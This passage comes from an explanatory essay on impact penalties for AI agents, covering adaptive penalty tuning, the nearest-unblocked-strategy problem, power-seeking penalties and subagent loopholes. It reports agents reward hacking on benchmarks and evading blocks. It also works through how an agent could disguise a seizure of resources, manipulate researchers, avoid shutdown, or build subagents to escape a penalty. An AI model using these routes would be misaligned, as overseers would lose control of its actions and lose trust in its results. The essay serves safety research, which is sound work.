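Overman and Bayati don't try to choose the right λ beforehand. Their system adjusts it while the agent works. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, scores every action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the default. After the agent acts, the system observes the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. It then updates the weight:

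new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The target is the rate of harm that the designers will accept, and η sets how much λ changes after each action. With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset the increase from one harmful action, so λ has no net change when 5% of actions are harmful.

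Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss settles at or below the target, whatever situations the agent meets. After n steps,

average loss ≤ target + ((λ_max − λ_start) ÷ η + 1) ÷ n

Here λ_max is the weight above which the agent always picks the default. It would be 0.6 in the strawberry example. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.3, the extra term after 300 steps would be 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, so a 5% target would guarantee an average loss of at most 6%.

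The proof assumes that the default is always harmless and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it. If they can barely distinguish a harmful action from the default, λ must be very high to stop the agent from choosing that action. The system also has to find out whether each action did harm. Short delays and random errors in this feedback weaken the guarantee only a little, but Overman and Bayati note that in many real settings the feedback is rare or comes from another fallible judge.

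The experimenters tested the method on the 300 programming tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which come from real software projects. For each task, the system chose among three code changes that an agent had made with different amounts of effort. The low-effort change was the cautious default. The experimenters had instructed the agent to make about half of the high-effort changes harmful.

| Setting | Harmful changes chosen | Tasks solved |
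|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Always the cautious option | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The harm rates are close to the targets, so the calibration works, but the penalty greatly reduces the number of tasks solved. At the 5% target, the system solved 43 tasks, seven more than the cautious option, and chose 15 harmful changes. With no penalty, it would have solved 87. The medium-effort changes were also all harmless, so a system that could identify the harmful changes wouldn't have needed to give up so many tasks. In this experiment, there are settings between no penalty and full caution, but they aren't very attractive.

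The penalty reduced reward less in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game in which players face moral choices. With a 15% target, the agent's rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and its average reward was about the same as without a penalty. The agent missed the 5% target, with a rate of 6.2% over 100 steps, probably because the extra term in the guarantee hadn't had time to shrink.

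Unlike a fixed λ, this λ can adjust when the agent or its situation changes. In another programming test, the chance that a high-effort change was harmful jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, and the harm rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target. This partly answers the worry that a more capable agent will change the thresholds, as long as people notice the harm and it is small enough for them to carry on afterwards.

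That condition fails for very rare catastrophes. Overman and Bayati say their method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for such events, so it needs to be combined with monitoring of individual actions. The update rule raises the penalty only after harm has happened, and lowers it after every harmless step. Applied to the four strawberry plans with the same η and a 5% target, the rule would lower λ from 0.6 to zero in 40 harmless steps, and the agent would then seize the world's resources.

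A target of zero would stop this loosening, because λ could then only rise. But if λ started too low, it would rise only after the first harmful action. To prevent any harmful action, the designers would have to set λ high enough from the start.

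## How a more capable agent gets around the penalty

The search for a safe λ relied on an impact measure that gives every harmful plan a high score. Such a measure is harder to write for an agent that can think of more plans.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

An impact penalty lowers the scores of plans that the impact measure rates as high-impact, and the agent then picks the plan with the best score. If a harmful plan was best because it served the task well, a close variant probably serves the task almost as well. If the measure doesn't rate that variant as high-impact, the variant becomes the new best plan.

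Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After an upgrade it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. The AI switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the programmers' list. When they penalise forcing drugs of any kind on people, the AI plans to build a separate machine that does it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements for heroin. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well. It keeps getting smarter until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

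Each patch in the story blocked every plan the AI could think of at the time, but failed once the AI could think of more.

Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem. The AI must be searching for any way to achieve its goal, so that it looks for another route when one is blocked. The domain must be too rich for the designers to check all the neighbouring plans. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, they could forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square serves the same purpose. Finally, the AI must lack an exact criterion for what people want, like the one a chess program has for winning. An agent working in the real world with an imperfect impact measure meets all three.

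The safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the argument but thought that maximising a goal minus an improvised penalty looked doomed from the start, so sensible people would build something else, such as agents that choose the actions their overseers would approve of. The entry's author replied that those agents would probably also end up maximising something over a rich space of options, which would bring the problem back.

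The size of the search matters because a gap does no harm until the agent finds it. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful, has a low measured impact, and does the task well enough for the agent to choose it. If plans are drawn independently, an agent that considers 100 of them has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 100,000 is almost certain to. Real plans aren't independent draws, and a clever agent would look for gaps deliberately, which would make it more likely to find one. But if the measure has no gaps, the chance stays at zero however many plans the agent considers.

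### A fifth plan for the strawberries

Suppose the strawberry agent becomes capable enough to think of a disguised seizure, in which it takes control of the world's resources, as before, but keeps nearly everything the measure tracks close to its baseline value. If the measure is Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of coarse quantities, the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai closing prices are almost what they would have been without the seizure. The plan has a 0.999 chance of success and a measured impact of 2.

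| Plan | Score at λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bench work | **0.10** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Automated laboratory | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Disguised seizure | −0.001 | **0.399** | **0.799** | **0.979** |
| Open seizure | −499 | −299 | −99 | −9.0 |

The disguised seizure beats the laboratory at every λ, because it is likelier to succeed and has a lower measured impact:

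disguised seizure − laboratory = (0.999 − 2λ) − (0.90 − 3λ) = 0.099 + λ

Raising λ only increases its lead. Bench work overtakes the seizure when 0.60 − λ exceeds 0.999 − 2λ, or when λ is above about 0.4. So the designers can still prevent the seizure with a strict penalty, but only by giving up the laboratory work, which is now never the best plan.

The safeguards for choosing λ fail here too. Turner's theorem gave a starting value of 0.1 for the original plans, but at that value the agent now chooses the disguised seizure. Designers who start at 0.8 and keep halving λ would see the agent do nothing at 0.8, bench work at 0.4, and the seizure at 0.2. A fixed limit on impact doesn't help either, since any limit that allows the laboratory's impact of 3 also allows the seizure's impact of 2.

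Greater capability can also help the designers. If the agent finds the bench method that succeeds 98% of the time with an impact of 1, it will prefer that method to the disguised seizure whenever λ is above about 0.02. The outcome then depends on whether the agent improves at harmless plans faster than at disguise. If it could also reduce the seizure's measured impact to 1, the seizure would score higher than the improved bench work at every λ. Only a λ of about 1 or more would then prevent the seizure, by making the agent do nothing.

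### Loopholes that current agents exploit

AI developers have recently seen many agents exploit gaps in a scoring rule, which they call *reward hacking*. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut when they could do the job honestly. It tested seven leading agents on small machine-learning tasks, each with a flaw planted in the data. In one task, the training data and the public test contained rows from the same sources, such as users or devices. An agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of learning the general pattern. This raised its public score but didn't help on a hidden test with new sources.

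The agents exploited a flaw in 57.1% of the runs, according to two AI judges. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often didn't engage with the task, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt warned against this kind of shortcut in half the runs, but the average rate in those runs was only 6.2 percentage points lower. In the runs that both judges counted as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time.

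The warning carried no penalty, so its small effect is only weak evidence of what a penalty in the score would do. The result does show that agents this capable readily find gaps in a scoring rule and often exploit them even when they don't need to.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 longer programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the written specification also required. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead wrote 2,900 lines of code that memorised the test inputs.

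Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though the gap never reached zero. The gap also includes ordinary programming errors, since a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it can't build a working system. A smaller gap could therefore mean better programming rather than fewer exploits. Zhao and colleagues also found that letting agents keep working didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. This result is more relevant to the argument about search, because longer searches turned up both better programs and better ways to pass the visible tests.

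The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more often is mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used programming tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of tasks, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) recorded rates ranging from zero (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, inferred no general effect of scale from such comparisons, because models also differ in training and prompting, and benchmarks differ in their tasks.

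There is better evidence that the exploits become more sophisticated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects cases in which developers closed one route and agents looked for another. For example, when the developers of a Qwen coding model blocked certain actions on GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, although the developers had blocked the actions outright rather than penalised them.

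Such exploits can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Designers who tune λ by watching an agent's results would face a similar problem if they couldn't tell which results were genuine.

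None of these agents had an impact penalty, and the loopholes were in the task score. The studies therefore support one step of the objection, that capable agents find gaps their designers left, but they don't show how many gaps a good impact measure would have. Test suites are also easy to exploit because they check a limited number of cases, whereas an impact measure is supposed to cover everything.

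### When every action has the maximum impact

A measure that covers everything can fail in the opposite way, by assigning an enormous impact to every action. Arbital's *Safe impact measure* considers measuring impact as the expected shift in the position of every atom. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones, and any action, even a sneeze, eventually rearranges the whole atmosphere. Counting the particles that an action influences doesn't work either, because even a moving hand, in Yudkowsky's example, pulls on the Moon.

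Once every plan has the same maximum impact M, the penalty no longer distinguishes between them:

score = task score − λM

When every plan gets the same penalty, subtracting it doesn't change how the plans rank, so the agent picks the one with the highest task score, as if there were no penalty. For example, if anything the agent does will change next month's weather, deliberately causing a hurricane adds nothing to its penalty.

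The agent's choice depends on whether doing nothing also has the maximum impact. If the baseline is the agent doing nothing, inaction has an impact of 0. If bench work, the laboratory and the open seizure all have an impact of 1,000, the agent does nothing when λ is above about 0.001 and seizes the world's resources when λ is below it. No setting makes it choose bench work or the laboratory, the two useful plans. If the baseline is instead a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, even an idle agent has the maximum impact, because its computer warms the air. Every option then receives the same penalty, so the agent seizes the world's resources at any λ.

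Tests on a weaker version might not reveal any of this, because the agent computes its impact from its own model of the world. An early model might cover the bench, the equipment and the people in the building, with only a few links between them. In that model, most actions would leave most things untouched, and the penalty would favour careful plans, as intended. If the agent later learns enough physics to work out that its every movement disturbs the atmosphere, all its impact numbers rise to the maximum, though nobody has changed the measure or λ. The tests were accurate for the earlier agent, but by the time the new one behaves differently, it may be too capable for people to switch off.

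With the do-nothing baseline, the upgraded agent would suddenly stop working, which would at least warn the designers. But they might think the penalty is too strict and lower λ, which is the wrong response to saturation.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong proposed getting around the problem by comparing the agent's forecasts instead of the two worlds themselves. An agent may know that moving a beaker will change where next year's hurricanes strike without having any idea where. Its forecast for each city is then the same whether or not it moves the beaker, so the difference is zero. This handles ordinary chaos well, but it makes the penalty depend on the agent's ignorance. If an agent released a poison without knowing who would drink it, its forecast for each person might hardly change, so the measure would also have to track the total number of victims. A better forecaster would also foresee more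 of its effects.

Greater capability also gives the agent more ways to cancel or prevent change. The agent that put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt offset an effect on a small scale. An agent that cures cancer could keep the world's death rate at its baseline by killing as many people as it saved. It could alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, or build a system to control the weather so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. A weak agent can't carry out these larger interventions, so testing one won't show whether the measure rewards them.

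### A penalty as a reason to seek power

Yudkowsky raised this worry in 2012, when Armstrong posted several early impact measures on the forum LessWrong. He predicted that an AI with such a penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to hold the world to the path it would have taken without the AI. In his view, a huge penalty based on the state of the world gives an AI a reason to exert great power.

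Another commenter correctly answered Yudkowsky's first objection by pointing out that the AI can always do nothing. If the task score lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, no plan with a measured impact above 1/λ can beat doing nothing, a limit TurnTrout later pointed out to Hobson. A large penalty therefore doesn't force the agent to do anything drastic, since it can avoid the whole penalty by doing nothing.

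An impact penalty depends on inaction having little effect, which might not always be true. For example, suppose people ask an AI whether a certain computer program ever stops. The answer would prove a theorem that leads to a new energy technology, and refusing to answer would reveal that the question is important. Both choices change the world a lot, and the AI can foresee this, so comparing forecasts doesn't remove the effect.

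Suppose the AI's silence has an impact of 100 because of how people react to it, while quietly manipulating the researchers so that nobody reacts has an impact of 5. At λ = 0.01, silence scores −1, and manipulation scores −0.05 even if it does nothing for the task. This agent would exert power over people purely to reduce its penalty, as Yudkowsky feared. Comparing each action with inaction at the same moment avoids this case, since silence then has no impact by definition.

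The reply also limits only measured impact. The disguised seizure has a measured impact of 2, far below the limit of 100 that applies at λ = 0.01. So the commenter's argument rules out drastic plans only if the measure captures their impact, which he acknowledged by asking for a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for massive nanotechnology.

The commenter thought this was achievable in a narrow case. The AI would work in a sealed box, the penalty would cover only what happened outside during the next hour, and people would destroy everything in the box except a short written answer. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure added anything beyond the short time limit, the short answer and the destroyed computer. The commenter agreed that his version was just a formal way of telling the AI to stay in the box. He was more doubtful than Armstrong that a low-impact AI could do useful work outside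 a box.

### Could a measure have no gaps?

Defenders of impact measures can answer that the AI in the happiness story got around a list of separate prohibitions. The programmers penalised heroin, then cocaine, then drugs in general, and each entry left a gap the AI could exploit. A measure built on one simple idea might leave no gaps. According to Arbital's entry, "impact on everything people care about" is a complicated quantity, but it can't be larger than "impact on everything", which might be much simpler. An agent that keeps the second small keeps the first small too, without having to know what people care about. The entry adds that aliens with quite different minds would probably arrive at a measure that people would also regard as safe. It is disputed whether anyone can define "everything" without drawing on human values.

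An impact measure has to cover so many kinds of change that no clever strategy can produce one it misses. Arbital describes an ideal version of this standard, the *Omni Test*, in which the agent suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. The measure passes if the agent still cannot greatly influence the future without a high impact score. The measure must also avoid saturation, so some useful plans must still get low scores.

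Turner adopted Arbital's condition when he proposed AUP in 2018. He added that confidence in a measure shouldn't depend on listing all the ways it could fail, which is the right requirement if the agent can think of failures that people can't. He also supported AUP with a proof that, if it covers every goal a computer program could express, any action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal also changes its ability to achieve some other goal. This means no action that helps with the task can have a penalty of exactly zero.

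But a penalty above zero can still be too small. The disguised seizure also has a positive impact, but the agent chooses it because its impact is 2 and the laboratory's is 3. Turner recognised that his theorem didn't settle how much impact the penalty would allow. AUP also passes the Omni Test, but he called that result trivial. An all-powerful agent can undo anything, so his unit of impact shrinks to zero, and a special rule then makes the agent do nothing.

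Turner listed several ways to game his measure. An agent could delay its effects until after the period the penalty covers. It could also build a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and feeds it matching observations, so that the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals appears unchanged while it freely pursues its real goal. He expected that more such tactics existed.

Turner proposed penalising any action that doesn't bring the task closer than doing nothing would. Each of these tricks seems to need at least one step whose only purpose is to reduce the penalty, so this one rule would apply to all of them. It works best when the agent's actions are small, because a large action such as "go to the store and buy food" can both advance the task and hide a trick. A capable agent would have a reason to look for small steps that also do both. Turner hoped the rule would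 lead to a proof that the known kinds of failure couldn't affect AUP, but he didn't yet have one.

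## Penalising gains in power, and the subagent problem

By 2020, Turner had shifted his focus from the tricks an agent might use to why it would use them. He thought an agent with the wrong goal would cause a catastrophe mainly because power would help it reach that goal. If so, a penalty on gaining power would remove the motive, and nobody would have to describe human values to the agent.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

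Turner's premise, which he called the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, is that when an agent's goal differs from what people want, the best plan for achieving that goal tends to be catastrophic because it gives the agent power.

Turner defined a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike would do this to nearly everyone, whatever they wanted. He thought most human catastrophes were of this kind. People who still have energy, time and skill can usually build something else they value, so losing one valuable thing seldom ruins the rest. He inferred that humanity's prospects stay reasonably good as long as people keep control over the future. He also claimed that, realistically, an agent would take that control away only to gain power for its own goal.

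The conjecture allows for exceptions, since Turner claimed only that catastrophic plans usually attract an agent because they would give it power. An agent whose goal is best served by doing nothing is harmless, however wrong the goal. An agent that values harm for its own sake has a reason to cause it even if it gains no power, and an AI that mismanages a power grid might set off a nuclear war by accident.

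If he is right, designers can tell an agent to make paperclips without gaining power. The agent could make its existing production a bit more efficient, but it would have a reason not to build many factories or copy itself. The penalty would also avoid some of the trouble with measuring the world, because it depends on the agent's own abilities. For example, moving a beaker may change where next year's hurricanes strike, but it hardly changes what the agent can achieve.

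Krakovna wasn't convinced that disaster would come mainly from AI gaining power. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world. She imagined an AI whose task is to design viruses in a laboratory. If it carelessly let one escape, the virus could kill most people without the AI becoming any better at designing viruses. A penalty on gains in the AI's ability to do its task would discourage it from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic.

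### Penalising the agent's own ability

Turner started from the AUP formula with a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on. The agent's ability to survive is a fairly good stand-in for its power, since hoarding resources, preventing shutdown and taking over the world all help it survive. He then looked for ways a superintelligent agent could get around this penalty, and changed the formula to block each one.

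The first problem was that an agent might become far better at its real task without becoming measurably better at surviving. For example, a goal-detecting device like the one Turner described earlier could keep the agent's measured ability to survive steady while its actual power grew. Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goal and instead measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own task. This closes the gap because any improvement at the task then raises the measured ability.

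The agent maximises its task reward minus the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so the most penalised reward the agent can get is never more than the most task reward it can get. Keeping its measured ability at the task low therefore also keeps the penalised reward it can get low.

The new penalty was too broad because it included the reward the agent received immediately, so an agent that made a paperclip was penalised for the paperclip itself. Turner therefore compared only what the agent could still achieve *after* the action. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to take whatever reward it can get in a single step.

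The next change was to how the penalty is scaled. The earlier formula divided the change in ability by the agent's ability under inaction, so the penalty shrank as the agent grew more powerful. A powerful agent also loses very little by waiting one step. Suppose its best action would leave it able to achieve 0.990 of its goal, and waiting would leave it able to achieve 0.989. The old penalty would be λ × 0.001 ÷ 0.989, or about 0.001λ. An agent facing shutdown in five minutes could prevent it with almost no penalty, because it could also wait a moment and prevent it then.

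Turner instead divided by how much worse waiting is than the best action. In the example, the penalty becomes λ × 0.001 ÷ 0.001, which is λ. A milder action that left the agent with 0.9892 would get a penalty of only 0.2λ. The penalty depends on how closely an action follows the agent's best plan, even when the absolute differences are tiny.

Finally, he stopped penalising losses. A loss of ability to achieve random auxiliary goals could be a sign of damage, but a loss measured against the agent's own goal often means the agent has chosen a cautious plan or used up a one-off reward, and designers want to allow both.

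Write R(s, a) for the immediate task reward from action a in state s, and V for the most task reward the agent could still collect from a given state, with later rewards counting for less. The states after acting and after waiting are s_a and s_∅, and Q(s, ∅) is the most the agent could collect if it waits now and then acts as well as possible. The result is

score = R(s, a) − λ × max( V(s_a) − V(s_∅), 0 ) ÷ ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

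where the agent uses expected values if it can't be sure which state will follow. If the denominator is zero because nothing beats waiting, the agent waits.

The designers still have to choose the comparison action ∅. Turner thought a randomly chosen action would work, as long as it didn't systematically help the agent become more capable.

### Long tasks and ordinary side effects

Turner tested the equation on the gridworld with an off-switch. A simple AUP agent without a model of its environment disables the switch when λ is 1 or less. With the new equation, it does so only when λ is 0.125 or less, so the designers can keep the switch working with a much weaker penalty.

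The same equation can stop an agent from starting a long task. Suppose an agent is ten steps from a reward of 1, there is only one route, and each step of delay leaves it slightly worse off. Each of the first nine steps is the best action available, so it incurs a penalty of about λ. The last step incurs none, because afterwards the agent has nothing more to gain. The total penalty is about 9λ, so the agent walks the whole way if λ is below about 1/9 and otherwise stays where it is. For a project of 1,000 steps, λ would have to be below about 0.001.

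The equation does better when the agent has both a harmless plan and a takeover available. If the takeover is its best plan, a step of bench work that brings the takeover no closer incurs no penalty, while each step of the takeover incurs a penalty of about λ. But equipment that is useful for bench work tends to help with a takeover too. Suppose each of the 1,000 steps in a laboratory project advances the takeover by a twentieth as much as the best step would. The project then incurs a total penalty of about 50λ, while a takeover that needs only ten steps incurs about 10λ. Turner had hoped that a catastrophe would incur at least ten times the penalty of any reasonable plan. He left it open whether the equation would favour mild plans in a rich environment.

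Shah doubted that the underlying idea made sense. An agent that pursues a goal over time does things now so that it can achieve more later, which is nearly the same as becoming more able to achieve the goal. Turner illustrated the idea with a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or find a better source of steel. Turner thought these were good questions and still felt there was a real distinction, though he had no definition of it.

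Krakovna objected that Turner had tested this version only on the shutdown gridworld, which was far from enough. She argued that experiments with random auxiliary goals couldn't replace the missing tests, because the two versions behave quite differently. She expected an agent using the new version either to do nothing or simply to maximise its task reward, depending on λ. Turner agreed that nobody had tested the new version thoroughly, and that Shah and others had given good arguments against his preliminary equations.

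She also argued that it couldn't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle. An agent that breaks a vase on its way to the strawberries doesn't get better at making strawberries, so it incurs no penalty for the vase. A penalty based on random goals might at least have counted the broken vase, since some of those goals might have needed it. Turner accepted that the new version would do badly in SafeLife, a test environment in which an agent can destroy patterns of living cells. He replied that he had designed it for superintelligent agents, which would know that breaking vases gets them into trouble and would avoid it as long as people had power over them. He also argued that a method has to prevent power-seeking if it is to prevent both power-seeking and broken vases.

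That answer makes sense for an agent whose misbehaviour people can see and punish. It doesn't cover the escaped virus, which people might notice too late. It also means this version gives up much of what designers wanted from an impact penalty.

Turner later accepted part of the criticism. When a reader pointed out that the equation penalises an agent for moving towards its objective, he called this weird and said he wasn't satisfied with the equation. He now preferred to penalise gains in the agent's average ability across many goals. That would restore some of the old formula's advantages, but it would also reopen the gap he had closed by using the agent's own goal.

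### A second robot in the corridor

A *subagent* is a separate agent that the first one builds or starts. Stuart Armstrong showed in 2020 that an agent could use one to escape AUP. His simplest case, in *Appendix*, takes place in a long corridor with a button at the far end. The agent's task is to get a robot onto the button. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one gains the ability to teleport anywhere, which represents great power.

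The designers discourage the agent from gaining that power by penalising changes in its ability to reach a second, red button that robots can reach only by teleporting. Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value with each turn of delay. The agent starts two moves from a teleporter and needs a third turn to jump, so its ability to reach the red button is 0.9³, or 0.729. Moving one step closer would raise this to 0.81. If λ is high, the penalty works as intended, and the agent avoids this change by zigzagging down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter.

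Now suppose there are spare robot parts beside the agent. Walking to the task button takes 30 turns, and building a second robot takes ten.

| Stage | Agent's ability to reach the red button | Ability if it had waited | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the second robot | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Switching it on | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Second robot acts, agent does nothing | Irrelevant | The same by definition | 0 |

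While building the second robot, the agent stays two moves from a teleporter, so its own ability doesn't change. It programs the second robot to stand still at first, so switching it on changes nothing either. From then on the agent does nothing, which is also the comparison action, so the penalty is zero whatever the second robot does. The second robot enters a teleporter and jumps to the task button on turn 13. The agent gets a reward worth about 0.25, compared with 0.04 for walking.

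The agent has to give up control for this to work. If it could order the second robot to press the red button, the penalty would in effect count the robot's abilities as the agent's own. Armstrong explained this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, where he also stated the general problem without subagents. The penalty depends on what the agent *could* do, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. An agent that makes itself unable to turn while walking can walk straight past a forbidden button without raising the penalty, because it can no longer reach the button.

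The argument also applies to Turner's version for superhuman agents, where the measured ability is the ability to do the task. Armstrong described how in a private message to Turner, who traced the problem to a commenter called Ofer. Suppose the agent can finish a subagent in ten turns. It writes a program under which a subagent finished on time holds the agent still for a turn and then starts on the task. A subagent finished a turn late starts on the task at once. Pausing for one turn during construction therefore costs the agent nothing, and continuing to build gains it nothing:

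V(after building for one more turn) = V(after waiting for one turn)

The numerator of the penalty is zero at every stage of building the subagent. If waiting were as good as the best plan, Turner's special rule would make the agent wait. But if some other plan is slightly better than building the subagent, the denominator is above zero, so the agent can build the subagent without penalty.

Armstrong worked these cases out by hand and didn't train an agent on them, so they show that the loophole exists but not how readily an agent would find it. He replied that he, a mere human, had found it. A superhuman agent could search much further, and the subagent would only have to make the penalty smaller than it would be under the alternatives, not bring it to zero.

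### Gaining ability and losing it

Whether a subagent defeats the penalty depends on the baseline and on whether the penalty counts gains or losses. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so once the subagent exists, the agent can avoid both kinds of penalty by doing nothing. The alternative is to compare the actual world with one in which the agent never acted.

| What the designers penalise | Compared with skipping one turn | Compared with never acting |
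|---|---|---|
| The agent gaining ability | Subagent escapes | Subagent mostly escapes |
| The agent losing ability | Subagent escapes | Penalty holds |

Under the second baseline, the difference between gains and losses comes from a simple inequality:

ability of agent and subagent together ≥ ability of the agent alone

If the agent has lost none of its own ability, the agent and its subagent together haven't lost any either, so a penalty on the agent's losses restrains them both. But capping the agent's own ability doesn't limit what the two could do together.

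Armstrong illustrated the case of losses with an agent that has the only pair of legs. Suppose the agent is five turns from the red button, so its ability to reach the button is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If it gives its legs to an independent robot, that ability drops to zero and the agent incurs a penalty. It can avoid the loss only if the robot will carry out its orders, in which case the two together keep the ability the designers wanted to preserve.

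A penalty on gains has the opposite effect, because the agent benefits from a robot that it *doesn't* control. The second baseline still limits the subagent somewhat. If the subagent went to press the red button, the first agent could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, and its measured ability would rise. So the rule "don't become able to press the button" weakens to "don't press it", and the subagent can collect any amount of power as long as it doesn't use that power to raise the auxiliary rewards.

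Turner's original AUP penalises both gains and losses in the agent's power. Armstrong compared the way an agent could get around this penalty to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card. The agent builds a subagent that would obey certain orders, which preserves the agent's measured power, but never gives those orders. In the extreme case, the subagent shuts the agent in a box and promises to obey orders that the agent will never give.

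These results are a bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability. Relative reachability penalises the loss of possibilities, and that restraint still holds under the second baseline. AUP was supposed to limit the agent's power, and a subagent removes that limit.

### Proposed repairs

Designers could compare the two worlds over a longer period by imagining that the agent follows a fixed policy for several turns after its action. Armstrong found that this doesn't help by itself. The agent can program the subagent to protect its measured ability for as long as the agent follows that policy, and to act freely once the agent does something else. If the fixed policy is to do nothing, and the agent really does nothing, the subagent can't tell the imagined case from the real one, so it stays under the weaker limits of the second baseline.

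Another idea is to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty. The designers would then have to define a subagent, and Armstrong didn't see how. An agent could set a boulder rolling towards a button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder might have done if it had chosen differently. The same is true of a robot programmed to go straight ahead.

One commenter considered removing the comparison with inaction, but noticed that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. They concluded that the penalty can't distinguish between people and subagents, and that a robust penalty would need a lot of built-in knowledge about its particular environment. Turner disagreed, because simple measures had already worked in more complex environments.

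Turner's earlier rule against steps that serve only to lower the penalty might catch the idle turn in the subagent's program. The agent's steps would have to be small enough that adding the idle turn is a separate step, because building the rest of the subagent does advance the task.

Another response is to avoid relying on AUP alone. Nayebi ranked AUP below deference, so an assistant in that scheme would need a person's approval before it built anything. The person would have to recognise a dangerous subagent in a plausible engineering plan.

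Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge in impact measurement, but he didn't think it was fatal. Critics had said several times before that AUP had failed, and each time the problem was a fixable design choice. He admitted that none of his changes had fixed this one, which was some evidence that it was harder. Armstrong thought the fundamental issue was the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, and Turner basically agreed. He wondered whether some design would remove the agent's incentive to do so, but didn't have one.

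### Turner's odds in 2020

Turner finished the series of essays containing this work in 2020 with a list of probabilities for its main claims. They include:

| Claim | Turner's probability in 2020 |
|---|---|
| A simple formula exists that would make a penalised objective avoid catastrophe | 25% |
| For superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's own ability is better than penalising gains in other abilities | 65% |
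| Some version of AUP solves side effects for agents below human level, across a very wide range of real tasks | 65% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| If the conjecture is true, a penalty that captured the intuitive idea of power would prevent catastrophe | 85% |

The last two figures imply about a 60% chance that both the conjecture is true and a faithful penalty on power would work. Turner was much less confident that anyone could write the penalty as a simple formula. Shah thought this mattered a great deal, because if designers could get an agent to follow the intuitive idea, "be nice" or "do what I mean" would also work. Turner replied that the question was still worth asking, because researchers can formalise many intuitions about power, even if imperfectly. Shah granted that power might be easier than niceness to define without referring to people, but thought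 his objections to the formal definitions would then apply.

The 25% figure also covered only whether a formula would reward the right behaviour. Turner later rejected the assumption that a reward function gives a trained agent its goal. If he is right, training an agent with a correct formula might still not give it the intended goal.

### What theorems about power establish

Turner tried to put the link between goals and power on a mathematical footing. In 2021, he and four co-authors defined the power of a state as

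power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)] over the goals the agent might have

Here γ is how much the next step counts compared with the present one. Subtracting R(s), the reward for the present state, leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence. The first factor stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. They proved that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal.

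Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, and we assign them four different rewards at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible assignments, so the agent would avoid it in the other three quarters.

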